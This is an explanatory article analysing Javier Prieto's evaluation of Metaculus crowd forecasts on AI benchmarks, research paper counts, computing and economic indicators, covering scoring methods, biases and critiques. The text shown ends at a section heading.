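# Javier Prieto's evaluation of Metaculus forecasts of AI progress

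## Which forecasts did Prieto evaluate, and why?

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) scored 69 forecasts about artificial intelligence that users of the website Metaculus made between December 2020 and April 2021. On average, the forecasts were slightly better than chance but worse than usual for the site. AI systems improved on standard tests faster than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Economic indicators also came in slightly lower than expected, though that could be due to luck.

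Prieto worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Javier Prieto*, he joined in 2021 and holds a double degree in physics and mathematics. He had already evaluated his colleagues' forecasts in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022). Open Philanthropy staff write down predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach some milestone within a year, and Prieto checked how many came true. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 as true or false. Their probabilities matched outcomes fairly well, except that events they had called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though just eight predictions fell in that range. The average Brier score, an error measure on which lower is better, was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for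 always answering 50%.

### How a Metaculus question works

Metaculus poses questions about future events, collects probabilities from anyone who registers, and combines them. Each question has an open date, a close date and a resolution date. Users can enter a forecast and revise it as often as they like until the close date. At resolution, as Metaculus explains, the site's administrators enter the true answer. If the facts are too unclear, or the question turns out to rest on a false assumption, they void it and nobody gets a score.

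One of the 69 questions concerned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test whether a program can name what a picture shows. Metaculus (2020) asked what the best accuracy would be on 14 June 2021, counting only a program's first guess for each picture. The question opened on 14 December 2020, closed on 13 February 2021 and resolved four months later at 86.78%. Other questions took much longer to resolve after closing. Metaculus (2021) asked how well the best program would find objects in COCO, another collection of photographs, two years later. That question closed in April 2021 after two months and resolved 22 months later, in February 2023.

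Prieto scored each forecast as it stood when the question closed. Nobody could revise a forecast after that, so his data record what people believed in early 2021, even for questions that resolved in 2023. The time from close to resolution, called the horizon, ranges from 120 to 735 days across the 69 questions.

Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction, one of two ways Metaculus combined users' forecasts into one. It gives more weight to users with good track records and then, as Metaculus staff describe it, "extremises" the result, pushing it away from the middle to offset people's habitual caution. The other aggregate, the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The extra steps in the Metaculus Prediction made little difference across the site as a whole. On questions that resolved in 2021, the two aggregates had Brier scores of 0.107 and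 0.108. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024.

All 69 questions were continuous, meaning that each answer was a number in a range and each forecast was a probability distribution over that range. Ordinary Brier scores apply only to yes-or-no questions, so Prieto used the log score instead. People usually summarize such a distribution by its quartiles. For the ImageNet question, the Metaculus Prediction put a quarter of its probability below 86.46%, half below 86.53% and three-quarters below 86.64%. The true figure, 86.78%, was above all three. The forecast had put 83% of its probability below the true figure, and this share is called the outcome percentile.

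An outcome percentile of 50% would mean that the result exactly matched the forecast's median. At 83%, AI did better than the crowd thought likely, but the result was only a mild surprise. The median was off by just a quarter of a percentage point, but the forecast was so narrow that this small error moved the result well above 50%. A wider forecast with the same median would have put the same result closer to 50%.

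On some tests, a lower score is better. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. The median forecast for perplexity on the One Billion Word test in January 2022 was 21.46. The true value was 20.25, and only 8% of the forecast's probability was below it. Prieto flipped the percentiles for these tests, so 8% became 92% and a high percentile always means faster progress than expected.

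In seven of the 69 rows of Prieto's data, the outcome percentile is inconsistent with the published quartiles. For the COCO question above, for example, the result of 65.4 is below the upper quartile of 66.2, so its percentile should be under 75%, but the data give 78%. Several of the mismatches are about this small. Two of the larger ones come from forecasts that were tightly concentrated around a single value, where a tiny change in the result changes the percentile a lot.

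### The tournament

The questions came from a contest that Open Philanthropy paid for. *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, a page from Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, records a $100,000 contract in July 2019 for work on forecasting the future of machine learning. The contest began on 9 December 2020. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, Metaculus hoped to gather a large set of AI forecasts over many time-frames and use it to train models that would combine forecasts better.

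The tournament offered $50,000 in prizes. It had three overlapping rounds of about 30 questions each, named after machine learning terms. The Maximum Likelihood Round ($7,000) concentrated on questions about six months ahead, the Hill Climbing Round ($9,000) on those about a year ahead, and the Deep Learning Round ($7,500) on those two years ahead. Another $20,000 went to the best forecasters across all three rounds, and $6,500 to essays on the future of AI. The top five in each category shared the prize money. Forecasters had to answer every question in a round to qualify for its prizes.

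That last rule affected who made up the crowd. The leaderboard of the Hill Climbing Round, on Metaculus' *Contests* page, lists 94 people. About 30 of them forecast at least 23 of the 24 questions it counts, and around 40 forecast only one. So the crowd forecasts came largely from a few dozen regulars, each of whom presumably brought much the same outlook to every question. Each question in Prieto's data had between 26 and 100 forecasters.

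Earlier analyses had mostly measured how accurate Metaculus was on AI. Prieto wanted to know whether its forecasts systematically overestimated or underestimated progress. An analysis from July 2021 had looked for such a bias and, in Prieto's summary, found weak and inconclusive evidence. Prieto chose this tournament partly because it offered newer data and partly because the prize money should have made people forecast more carefully.

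It is uncertain how many of the forecasts Prieto evaluated could affect a prize. Each round also included long-range questions, some reaching past 2030, which could not count towards prizes because Metaculus would have paid out long before they resolved. In one notice, Metaculus told entrants that the cut-off was around mid-February 2022. If it kept to that, 23 of Prieto's 69 forecasts, a third, did not count. But in another notice, Metaculus described the excluded questions as usually running for more than two years, which would mean that most of the 23 did count. The leaderboard of the Deep Learning Round, also among Metaculus' *Contests*, credits people with up to 26 questions, and it is hard to see how that round could have had a prize without its two-year questions, so they most likely counted. Entrants who read only the first notice may have thought otherwise while they were forecasting.

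Forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, answered the questions at the same time. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* records $121,124 in March 2021 for Hypermind to run the contest with Metaculus. Prieto left out the Hypermind forecasts, so his results cannot distinguish the habits of Metaculus users from those of forecasters in general.

### The 69 questions

Prieto counts 111 questions in the tournament, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Metaculus lists only 88 across the three rounds, presumably because some of its entries cover several dates. The questions fall into four categories.

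| Category | Questions | Distinct measures | Example | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 13 | Best score for detecting objects in the COCO photographs, January 2022 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Research papers | 17 | 6 | Papers on reinforcement learning posted to arXiv, December 2020 to June 2021 | 1,700 | 1,590 |
| Computing | 10 | 5 | Combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, November 2021, in exaFLOPS | 3.95 | 3.04 |
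| Economic indicators | 10 | 6 | Weight of information technology and communications in the S&P 500 share index, June 2021 | 39.20% | 39.16% |

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, often before a journal accepts them. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

The number 69 makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 measures, because Metaculus asked about most of them for two or three different dates. Nineteen of the 32 concern computer vision, eleven concern language, and two concern a single Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The outcomes of repeated questions also depend heavily on one another. SQuAD2.0, a test of answering questions about short passages of text, appears three times, for June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023. The best score was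 90.94 on all three dates, so one result settled three questions. The outcome percentiles were 88%, 35% and 11%, because the crowd expected too little at first and then expected improvements that did not happen.

Two of the answers are also in some doubt. Metaculus built an Image Classification Performance Index out of several vision tests, and Prieto's data give its value as 120.87 for June 2021 and 123.71 for January 2022. The question pages from Metaculus (2020) and Metaculus (2021) now show 118.29 and 121.13. Both are lower by exactly 2.58, which looks more like a single correction to the index than two separate errors. The change makes little difference for June 2021, since the result stays above the forecast's upper quartile. But it moves the January 2022 result from just above the median to clearly below it, which turns a tiny underestimate of progress into an overestimate.

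### The other 42

Some of the questions that Prieto had to leave out have since resolved. One from Metaculus asked for the best accuracy in December 2024 on miniImageNet, a test of recognising a kind of object after seeing one example of it. The Community Prediction was 88.1% and the result was 86.11%, which was also the result for the February 2023 version of the question. Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*, on how much graphics performance a dollar buys, now has a third result, 80.1. The two that Prieto scored were 40.8 and 23.2, from a time when graphics cards were scarce and expensive.

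Many other questions are still pending. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) is due to resolve on 13 December 2026, with a median forecast of 204, against 128.94 in February 2023. Several Metaculus questions about the number of arXiv papers run until 2030 or 2031. Simply adding these questions to the 69 once they resolve would be a mistake. The index question stayed open until February 2025, so its final forecast includes four years of news that forecasters in early 2021 did not have.

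### Vetting and funding

Prieto warned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted the results, and that the conclusions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's. He published his spreadsheet and code and invited corrections. Five people gave feedback or editing help before publication, and Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, caught some errors afterwards.

Prieto was not a disinterested party either, because his employer, Open Philanthropy, had paid for the tournament. It also gave Metaculus $5.5 million to improve its platform and services. Tereick (2024), announcing a dedicated programme of forecasting grants at Open Philanthropy, mentions that Prieto had recently moved over from Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team, which had handled those grants until then. According to Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser had investigated the Hypermind contract. He was also one of the people who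 gave Prieto feedback. Prieto's verdict on Metaculus was lukewarm at best, which lessens the worry that a funder will go easy on a project it has paid for.

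## How accurate were the forecasts, compared with chance and with Metaculus's other questions?

The Metaculus Prediction did better than chance on 48 of the 69 questions. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with zero for chance and 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" on these questions. That describes the average fairly, but the average depends heavily on how the score works and on six unusual questions.

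### The log score

Someone who knew nothing about a question could spread their probability evenly over its range. The log score compares the forecast with that flat distribution at one point, the true answer:

log score = log₂ (density the forecast gave the true answer ÷ density of the flat distribution)

A forecast scores 1 if it gave the actual outcome twice the density that a flat forecast would, 0 if it gave the same density, and −1 if it gave half. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the log score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by entering what they really believe.

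The formula above uses base 2, which is probably right but not certain. Metaculus used base 2 in its old points system and the natural logarithm in the scores that replaced it in late 2023, after Prieto's analysis. When a reader asked about the score, Prieto replied that in base 2 it measures bits of information gained over a flat distribution, but he did not explicitly say that his own figures were in base 2. His figures can't come from the newer rules, because those add a small amount of probability everywhere, so no log score can fall below about −4.6, and his lowest is −8.07. An average score of 0.70 corresponds to about 1.6 times the flat density in base 2, and twice the flat density with natural logarithms. The choice of base doesn't affect comparisons between scores that use the same one.

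The question on detecting objects in the COCO photographs in June 2021 shows how a forecast can be nearly right and still score badly. The median forecast was 57.36 and the result was 58.70, a miss of about 2%. But half the forecast's probability was between 57.32 and 57.61, and its density at the true answer was about a sixth of what a flat distribution would have given, so it scored −2.61. According to Prieto, the crowd expected roughly no change from the existing record, and then a new paper beat that record about a month after the question closed.

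The crowd was more cautious about the same test in January 2022. Its median missed by 4.44 points, more than three times as much as before, but its score was slightly better, at −2.17, because the middle half of the forecast covered 4.48 points, which made the result less surprising.

A forecast can also miss by a lot and still score well. The crowd's median for the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in November 2021 was 30% too high, but the forecast scored 0.88. This is partly because the flat distribution can be very easy to beat. If Metaculus doubles the range of a question and forecasters change nothing, the flat density halves and everyone's score goes up by exactly 1, which is more than the average score in this tournament. The choice of range therefore has a lot of influence over how far a crowd seems to beat chance.

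### The scores

The median score was 0.868, and the middle half of the scores ran from −0.165 to 1.502. The averages differ by category, as calculations from Prieto's data show:

| Category | Questions | Mean log score | Median log score | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 19 |
| Research papers | 17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 14 |
| Computing | 10 | −0.60 | 0.87 | 7 |
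| Economic indicators | 10 | 1.21 | 1.70 | 8 |

If the 69 questions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall mean runs from about 0.18 to 1.22, which excludes both zero and 2.17. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the questions overlap.

Computing has a respectable median score, but its mean is negative because of two questions on how much performance a dollar buys in a graphics card (GPU). For June 2021, the crowd put half its probability between 60.90 and 65.93, and the answer was 40.80. For January 2022, it put half between 63.69 and 73.77, and the answer was 23.20. The scores were −8.07 and −5.67, by far the worst in the tournament. Prieto blames a price spike caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, both of which he regards as temporary. Excluding these two questions raises the overall mean from 0.70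 to 0.93.

The four best scores, all on benchmarks, raise the average. Two of them, 5.94 and 5.92, come from language tests in June 2021 on which the crowd confidently and correctly predicted that the record would barely move. The same kind of forecast failed on COCO. When a forecast is that narrow, a single new paper can turn one of the best scores into one of the worst.

The other two, at 6.82 and 5.34, come from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In both cases the answer was 43,791, the lowest value that the question allowed. For February 2023, the crowd's median was almost 1.5 million, about 34 times too high. The forecast still scored well because it also had a sharp peak at the bottom of the range, and the log score depends only on the density at the answer. Prieto calls the earlier of the two scores "slightly fake". Similarly, the February 2023 forecast for WikiSQL, a test of turning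 questions into database commands, scored 2.47 even though essentially all of it was above the answer.

Without the four highest scores, the overall mean drops to 0.37, and the remaining 28 benchmark questions average 0.04, which is no better than chance. Without all six extreme questions, the overall mean is 0.60. The median changes much less, staying at 0.87 without the graphics card questions and falling to 0.82 without the four highest scores. The typical forecast was therefore moderately better than a flat distribution, but the exact mean deserves little weight.

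### Horizon and crowd size

Prieto found no sign that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, whether or not he adjusted for the category of question. In his data, the 23 questions that resolved about two years after closing have a mean score of 0.73, and the other 46, which resolved within 373 days, have a mean of 0.69.

Prieto's data are too noisy to rule out a substantial effect of horizon on score. His 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per day. The longest horizon was 615 days longer than the shortest, so the interval allows for a fall of 1.2 between the two, which is more than the average score.

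He also found no correlation between the score and the number of forecasters or forecasts. He notes that this is in mild tension with an analysis of a larger set of Metaculus questions, in which bigger crowds did better. But the bigger crowds in that analysis may have done better because they knew more, since questions gather both forecasters and information over time. Prieto also suspects that even the smallest crowds in this tournament were already big enough. He cites the prediction site Manifold Markets, which found that having more than about 15 traders made little difference to calibration, or how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events. Crowd size also varied with horizon, and none of the two-year questions had more than 39 forecasters, while some of the shorter ones had 80 or more.

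### Was the comparison fair?

Prieto offers two possible reasons why the crowd scored so far below the site's average of 2.17, despite the prize money: the questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less or poorer effort into them. In a comment on Prieto's post, Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus added a third. Prieto scored each forecast when its question closed, and many of these questions closed unusually early. In Prieto's data, 32 of the 69 closed more than a year before they resolved. Other questions on the site typically stay open until much closer to resolution, so forecasters can use much more recent news for their final forecasts. Mühlbacher suggested averaging each question's score over the whole time it was open, though he guessed that the overall results would be similar. Prieto had not checked how early other questions closed, and he agreed that this was an important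 caveat.

This objection could hold despite the finding that horizon made no difference. Every question in the tournament closed at least 120 days before it resolved, so the data contain no late forecasts to compare with the early ones. Vasco Grilo, who had analysed Metaculus's accuracy in March 2023, collected Brier scores, for which lower is better, on yes-or-no questions about all subjects. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.087 at resolution, 0.106 a month earlier and 0.111 a year earlier, so most of the loss came within the last month. If AI questions behave the same way, early closing would hurt the tournament's scores even though horizon had no visible effect within the tournament. This is only a plausible explanation, however, because the figures for different times cover different sets of questions, and the Community Prediction got steadily worse further out, from 0.092 to 0.145.

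The ranges are another problem with the comparison. If Metaculus gave its other questions wider ranges, relative to what forecasters could reasonably expect, that alone would raise their scores. The gap between 0.70 and 2.17 is about one and a half doublings.

Prieto's second comparison was with a series of AI questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Of the 34 that had resolved, 11 were continuous, with an average log score of 1.766, and 23 were yes-or-no, with an average of 0.246. There was very weak evidence that the forecasters were underconfident on the yes-or-no questions. Eleven continuous questions are too few to show that this group did better than the tournament's crowd, and the two sets of questions were also different. If the group's scores on those 11 varied as much as the tournament's did, the margin of error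 on their average would be well over a point in each direction, about as large as the difference between the two averages.

Mühlbacher also objected to Prieto's remark that about 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution, because readers might take 70% for a poor result. The sum of two dice has 11 possible totals, so a flat forecast gives each a probability of 1/11. A perfect forecaster gives each total its true probability, such as 1/6 for 7 and 1/36 for 2, but beats the flat forecast only when the total is between 5 and 9. That happens about 67% of the time, slightly less than the Metaculus crowd's 70%.

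The perfect dice forecaster in the example averages only 0.19 in base 2, far less than the crowd's 0.70, because nobody can know much in advance about the total of two dice. A low average score can therefore mean either that the forecaster was bad or that there was little to know.

Prieto liked the example but drew a different lesson from it. He replied that anyone who knows the dice are fair has a better starting point than a flat distribution, and should measure forecasts against that. He had assumed that a flat distribution, or one that is flat on a logarithmic scale, was the best starting point available for these questions. That seems too generous to the crowd, because most of the questions concerned quantities with a published history, and extending the past trend would often be a better baseline.

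### The argument over yes-or-no questions

The same disagreement had come up a few months earlier over different questions. In March 2023, Grilo reported that the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 for questions on all subjects. For a single forecast, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so Grilo described the Community Prediction's performance on AI as close to random. He also noted that the Metaculus Prediction did much better in the same category, with 0.168, and that Metaculus filed some AI questions under other categories.

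In a reply published at the end of May, Metaculus (2023) pooled four AI categories, which gave 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, and found a Brier score of 0.207 for the Community Prediction and 0.182 for the Metaculus Prediction. Metaculus argued that the figure of 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. The company was assessing its own product, but others could check the result, because it pointed a reader who asked for the data to its public interface and offered to share the code.

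Metaculus mainly argued that a poor score can reflect difficult questions rather than poor forecasting. If an event has a 40% chance and a forecaster says 40%, the expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, barely better than 0.25, though nobody could have given a better forecast. In general, a perfectly calibrated forecast of probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 29% and 71%. Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the crowd's average probability on each of the 64 questions was exactly right. Even then, the crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

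The simulation shows that the crowd's score is compatible with good calibration, but a calibrated forecast can still be useless. If 36.5% of AI questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who says 36.5% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one question from another. Grilo calculated that this forecaster would score 0.232 on the AI questions he had studied, which is better than the 0.237 he reported for the crowd. The crowd's 0.207 in Prieto's evaluation is also less impressive compared with 0.232 than with the chance score of 0.25. However, nobody knew the 36.5% in advance, and Grilo's set of questions was not the same as Prieto's.

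Differences in difficulty also undermine the comparison with other subjects. On questions where every event had a 15% chance, a perfect forecaster would score 0.126, the average for the whole site. If Metaculus asks many questions with lopsided odds about other subjects and more with near-even odds about AI, the crowd could be equally skilled at both and still produce the gap that Grilo found. Metaculus suspects that its AI questions are harder, but its figures don't show whether they are.

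### A different score for continuous questions

In the same reply, Metaculus scored 88 continuous AI questions with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It works by turning one continuous question into many yes-or-no questions. Take the COCO test again. A distribution over possible results implies a probability that the result will be at most 57, another that it will be at most 58, and so on for every value in the range. The CRPS is the average of the Brier scores for all of these:

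CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(t) − 1[x ≤ t])² dt

Here Metaculus has rescaled the range to run from 0 to 1. The true answer is x, F(t) is the forecast probability that the answer is at or below t, and 1[x ≤ t] is 1 if the true answer is at or below t and 0 otherwise. As with the Brier score, lower scores are better.

The Community Prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, against 0.172 for a flat distribution. Their errors were therefore 44% and 40% lower, a much larger margin than Prieto's "narrowly" suggests. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the Community Prediction did as badly as the flat distribution less than 0.1% of the time.

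Many of the questions must be the same as Prieto's, because one of the four categories that Metaculus pooled was the Forecasting AI Progress series. The results differ partly because Metaculus averaged scores over the whole life of a question, and partly because of the choice of score. Under CRPS, a narrow forecast that just misses gets only a small penalty, roughly the size of the miss as a fraction of the range. The COCO forecast for June 2021 would therefore score much better, while the second *Montezuma's Revenge* forecast would score much worse because most of its probability was far from the answer.

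Metaculus acknowledged that its crowd had been overconfident on the continuous AI questions it forecast worst, and that the Metaculus Prediction's extremising made this worse. A reader quoted average log scores on AI questions of 0.969 for the Community Prediction and 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction. Prieto scored only the Metaculus Prediction, so his results may slightly understate the crowd's accuracy.

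## Did the forecasters expect too little AI progress or too much?

Prieto's main finding is that the Metaculus crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on most other things. His data support this, but the benchmark result is less secure than his significance tests suggest. It depends heavily on questions about June 2021, and the underestimate had disappeared by February 2023.

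### The test

The log score measures how good a forecast was but not which way it erred, so Prieto used the outcome percentiles to find the direction. If forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of the results should fall below the 10th percentile of their forecasts, half below the 50th, and so on, so the outcome percentiles should spread evenly from 0% to 100% over many questions. A cluster near 100% means the crowd expected too little progress, and a cluster near 0% means it expected too much. Clusters at both ends mean the forecasts were too narrow.

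Prieto used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles. The test measures the largest gap, at any percentile, between the share of outcomes at or below it and the share expected from an even spread. Recalculated from his spreadsheet, that gap is about 13 percentage points, because 12 of the 69 outcomes, or 17%, came in at or below the 4th percentile. A gap of about 16 points would have been significant at the 5% level, so the test did not reject an even spread. Prieto reported no evidence of bias across the whole set.

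This does not show that the forecasts were unbiased. The mean outcome percentile over all 69 questions is 44%, and a perfectly calibrated crowd would have a mean at least that far from 50%, in either direction, only about 7% of the time.

Opposite errors can also cancel. If a crowd's benchmark percentiles all fell between 50% and 100% and its paper-count percentiles all fell between 0% and 50%, the pooled percentiles could spread evenly, and the test would then miss the bias on both subjects. Weather researchers know this problem well because they use the same kind of check. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, recall an example in which two opposite biases and one overly wide forecast together produce a flat distribution. They complain that forecasting centres still treat flatness as proof of reliability. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability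 analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, recommended sorting the forecasts into groups and testing each group, since a reliable forecaster should produce an even spread within every one.

### The split by category

Prieto did this with his four categories. The figures below were calculated from his spreadsheet. The intervals treat the questions as independent. The last two columns count results that showed faster progress than the forecast's upper quartile or slower progress than its lower quartile.

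| Category | Questions | Mean outcome percentile | 95% interval | Faster than upper quartile | Slower than lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63% | 52% to 74% | 15 | 7 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37% | 21% to 54% | 0 | 3 |
| Computing | 10 | 24% | 8% to 40% | 0 | 4 |
| Research papers | 17 | 23% | 13% to 32% | 0 | 9 |

If the crowd had been calibrated, about eight of the 32 benchmark results would have beaten the upper quartile of its forecasts, but 15 did. Among the other 37 results, about nine should have beaten it, and none did.

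Prieto also ran a regression comparing the other three categories with benchmarks. All three were lower, with p-values under 0.01. He first wrote that benchmarks differed significantly from every other category, then later added "perhaps with the exception of economics", because the confidence intervals for benchmarks and economics overlap by two percentage points. The overlap is a slightly odd reason for this caveat, since two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the means is significant, and the regression tests that difference directly.

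A better reason to doubt the economic result is that two share-price questions account for most of it. One was about Alphabet, Google's parent company, which was worth about $1.46 trillion when the question closed. The median forecast for its market value in February 2023 was $1.84 trillion, but the result was $1.05 trillion. Prieto thought the forecast "surprisingly bullish" even before the stock market slump of 2022 made it look worse. The other question was about IGM, a fund that holds technology shares, and that forecast was also too high. Without these two questions, the economic mean rises from 37% to 46%, which is close to no bias.

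The computing result is more robust. A temporary price spike disrupted the forecasts on the two graphics card questions, but leaving those questions out raises the mean only from 24% to 30%, and the interval (12% to 48%) still excludes 50%.

### How firm is the benchmark result?

Both of Prieto's significance tests assume that the questions are independent. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, a 2001 paper on weather forecasting, warns that a test for evenness needs samples far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. The 32 benchmark questions do not meet this condition, because they repeat 13 measures. Three of the high percentiles (97%, 93% and 78%) come from COCO, an object-detection benchmark.

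A crude correction is to average the percentiles within each measure and treat the 13 averages as the data. The mean barely changes, to 62%, but the interval widens to 45–79%. Because this interval includes 50%, the benchmark bias is no longer significant.

Whether the bias is significant depends on one Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Both of its results were at the very bottom of the allowed range, where the outcome percentile has to be 0% whatever anybody forecast. Without the game, the mean of the other 12 measures is 67% and the interval runs from 53% to 81%, so the bias is significant again. Leaving it out is arguably fair for January 2022, because the median forecast was only 4% above the result and a percentile of zero badly overstates the error. It is harder to justify for February 2023. The Community Prediction in Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is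 un-augmented* (2021) had a median of 1.08 million and put 39% of its probability above 1.5 million, so forecasters did expect a breakthrough, but the result was 43,791.

The Atari game is an extreme case of a general problem with percentiles on benchmarks. A record can stand or improve, but it can't get worse, so a sensible forecast often puts a large share of its probability on "no change". If a forecaster gives 60% to the record standing and it does stand, the outcome percentile could be anything from 0% to 60%, depending on how much of that 60% is counted as below the result. Metaculus draws smooth curves, which turn that probability into a narrow peak, but the percentile still depends on where in the peak the result falls. On three language tests in June 2021, the results fell inside such peaks and had percentiles of 50% or 51%. The February 2023 result on WikiSQL, the database-command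 test, was also an unchanged record, but almost all the forecast lay above it, so its percentile was 0%. Dropping the three zeros (two for the Atari game and one for WikiSQL) would raise the mean percentile from 63% across all 32 questions to 69%.

### The bias faded with distance

The same data look rather different when sorted by target date. The third column covers the seven benchmarks that Metaculus asked about for all three dates.

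| Target date | All benchmarks | Same seven benchmarks | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 77% | 80% | 34% |
| January 2022 | 65% | 67% | 20% |
| February 2023 | 47% | 50% | 13% |

The crowd clearly underestimated benchmark progress over the first few months, but was about right on average over two years. The forecasts for miniImageNet, a test of recognising objects from a single example, were typical. The median forecast for June 2021 was 82.97% accuracy, and the result was 84.81%. For February 2023, the crowd expected 89.93%, and the result was 86.11%.

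Five of the 11 benchmark questions for February 2023 excluded models trained on extra data, which shut out some of the strongest systems. This change in the rules doesn't explain the low average, because those five questions have a mean of 67%, against 31% for the other six. Compared with the previous date on which Metaculus asked about the same measure, percentiles fell by about 20 points with the restriction and 15 without it.

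It seems more likely that the forecasters assumed steady improvement over two years, while several of the records did not change. On six of the 11 measures, the February 2023 result was the same as the result for the previous date. Some of these tests were old by then, and researchers may have lost interest in them.

Across all categories, the 23 questions that resolved about two years after closing have a mean percentile of 33%, against 49% for the other 46. Horizon made no visible difference to the log scores, but it seems to have affected the direction of the errors. Horizon, like category, is therefore a way to divide the forecasts into those that were too cautious and those that were too bold. However, the 23 questions share one period, which included the 2022 slump, so it is hard to tell whether their lower mean percentile reflects the long horizon or an unusual two years.

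### Why the crowd missed

Prieto saw no common cause behind the biggest surprises, but he repeatedly notes in the spreadsheet that forecasters stuck too closely to the current record on benchmarks. On PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling every part of a photograph, they drifted towards "no change" as weeks went by without new results. After the question closed, a paper beat the record by an amount that Prieto found unsurprising given the trend over several years. Similarly, an early forecast of the image classification index for June 2021 was quite close to the eventual value, but the crowd then lowered its forecast. Prieto points out that researchers tend to publish in bursts around big conferences, so a month or two without new results is weak evidence about the underlying pace.

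On the One Billion Word test, somebody beat the record a few days before the question for January 2022 closed. The Metaculus Prediction then had a very narrow peak around the new figure, while the Community Prediction stayed more spread out. Prieto took this to mean that the top forecasters expected nothing more to happen before the question resolved, while the others either had missed the latest result or were less overconfident.

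Other misses seem to reflect confusion more than caution, so they are weak evidence about whether people expect AI to advance slowly. On Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, the crowd's forecast was below the record listed on the website Papers With Code the whole time the question was open, and Prieto said he had no idea why. The fine print of the question on WikiText-103, a language test, restricted how models could be trained, so the obvious sources listed models that did not count.

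The benchmark underestimates were also small in absolute terms. On none of the 15 questions where the result beat the upper quartile was the median off by more than 8%. The percentiles are high mostly because the forecasts were so narrow. (A small miss can still matter on a test where the best systems already score close to 90%.)

Forecasts of research paper counts tended to err in the opposite direction, because forecasters expected rapid growth to continue and it slowed. On Metaculus, the Community Prediction for the number of natural language processing papers in 2021 was 9,585, almost the same as the Metaculus Prediction, but the actual number was 8,066. Prieto notes that growth was surprisingly weak and that Metaculus had expected exponential growth to continue. Total submissions to arXiv grew by only about 2% in 2021, far less than in previous years, probably because of the pandemic.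 Submissions in machine learning fields kept growing, but those in computer science as a whole grew more slowly than before.

Most of the overestimate comes from papers on computer vision, language and reinforcement learning, three large fields with mean percentiles between 7% and 9%. The mean percentiles for three smaller subjects (AI safety and interpretability, few-shot learning, and models that combine text with images or sound) range from 34% to 47%. When results are averaged within each of the six subjects, as above for benchmarks, the interval is still entirely below 50%. But a single slowdown on arXiv could have affected all six subjects, so this is closer to one forecasting error than to six separate ones.

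Prieto wrote that when a forecast was too bullish, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. His spreadsheet doesn't support this, since it has 14 results below the 10th percentile and 24 between the 10th and the 50th. Results below the 10th percentile were still more common than they would have been if the forecasts had been calibrated. They made up 37% of the 38 results below the median, when calibrated forecasts would have put only a fifth there.

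### What Prieto made of it

Prieto tentatively suggests that AI is advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests, while the attention it gets and its effect on the "real world" lag behind. He lists several problems with this interpretation, including that some of the indicators may have little to do with AI. As far as he could tell, the 500 fastest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the top machines lack the graphics chips that AI training relies on. Counts of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth.

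The objection about supercomputers is fair, but it applies to only some of the computing questions. Two others were about the most computing power ever used to train an AI system, which is directly relevant to AI progress, and the crowd's forecasts were too high on both. Its median forecast for February 2023 was 81% above the result. But apart from the two share-price questions, there is very little economic evidence for a lag in real-world effects, and share prices fall for many reasons unrelated to how useful AI is.

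Prieto's last reservation is that most of the questions resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he felt that the world had changed since. Forecasts from early 2021 may be a poor guide to how people forecast AI once it was in the news every day.

### An earlier study leaned the other way

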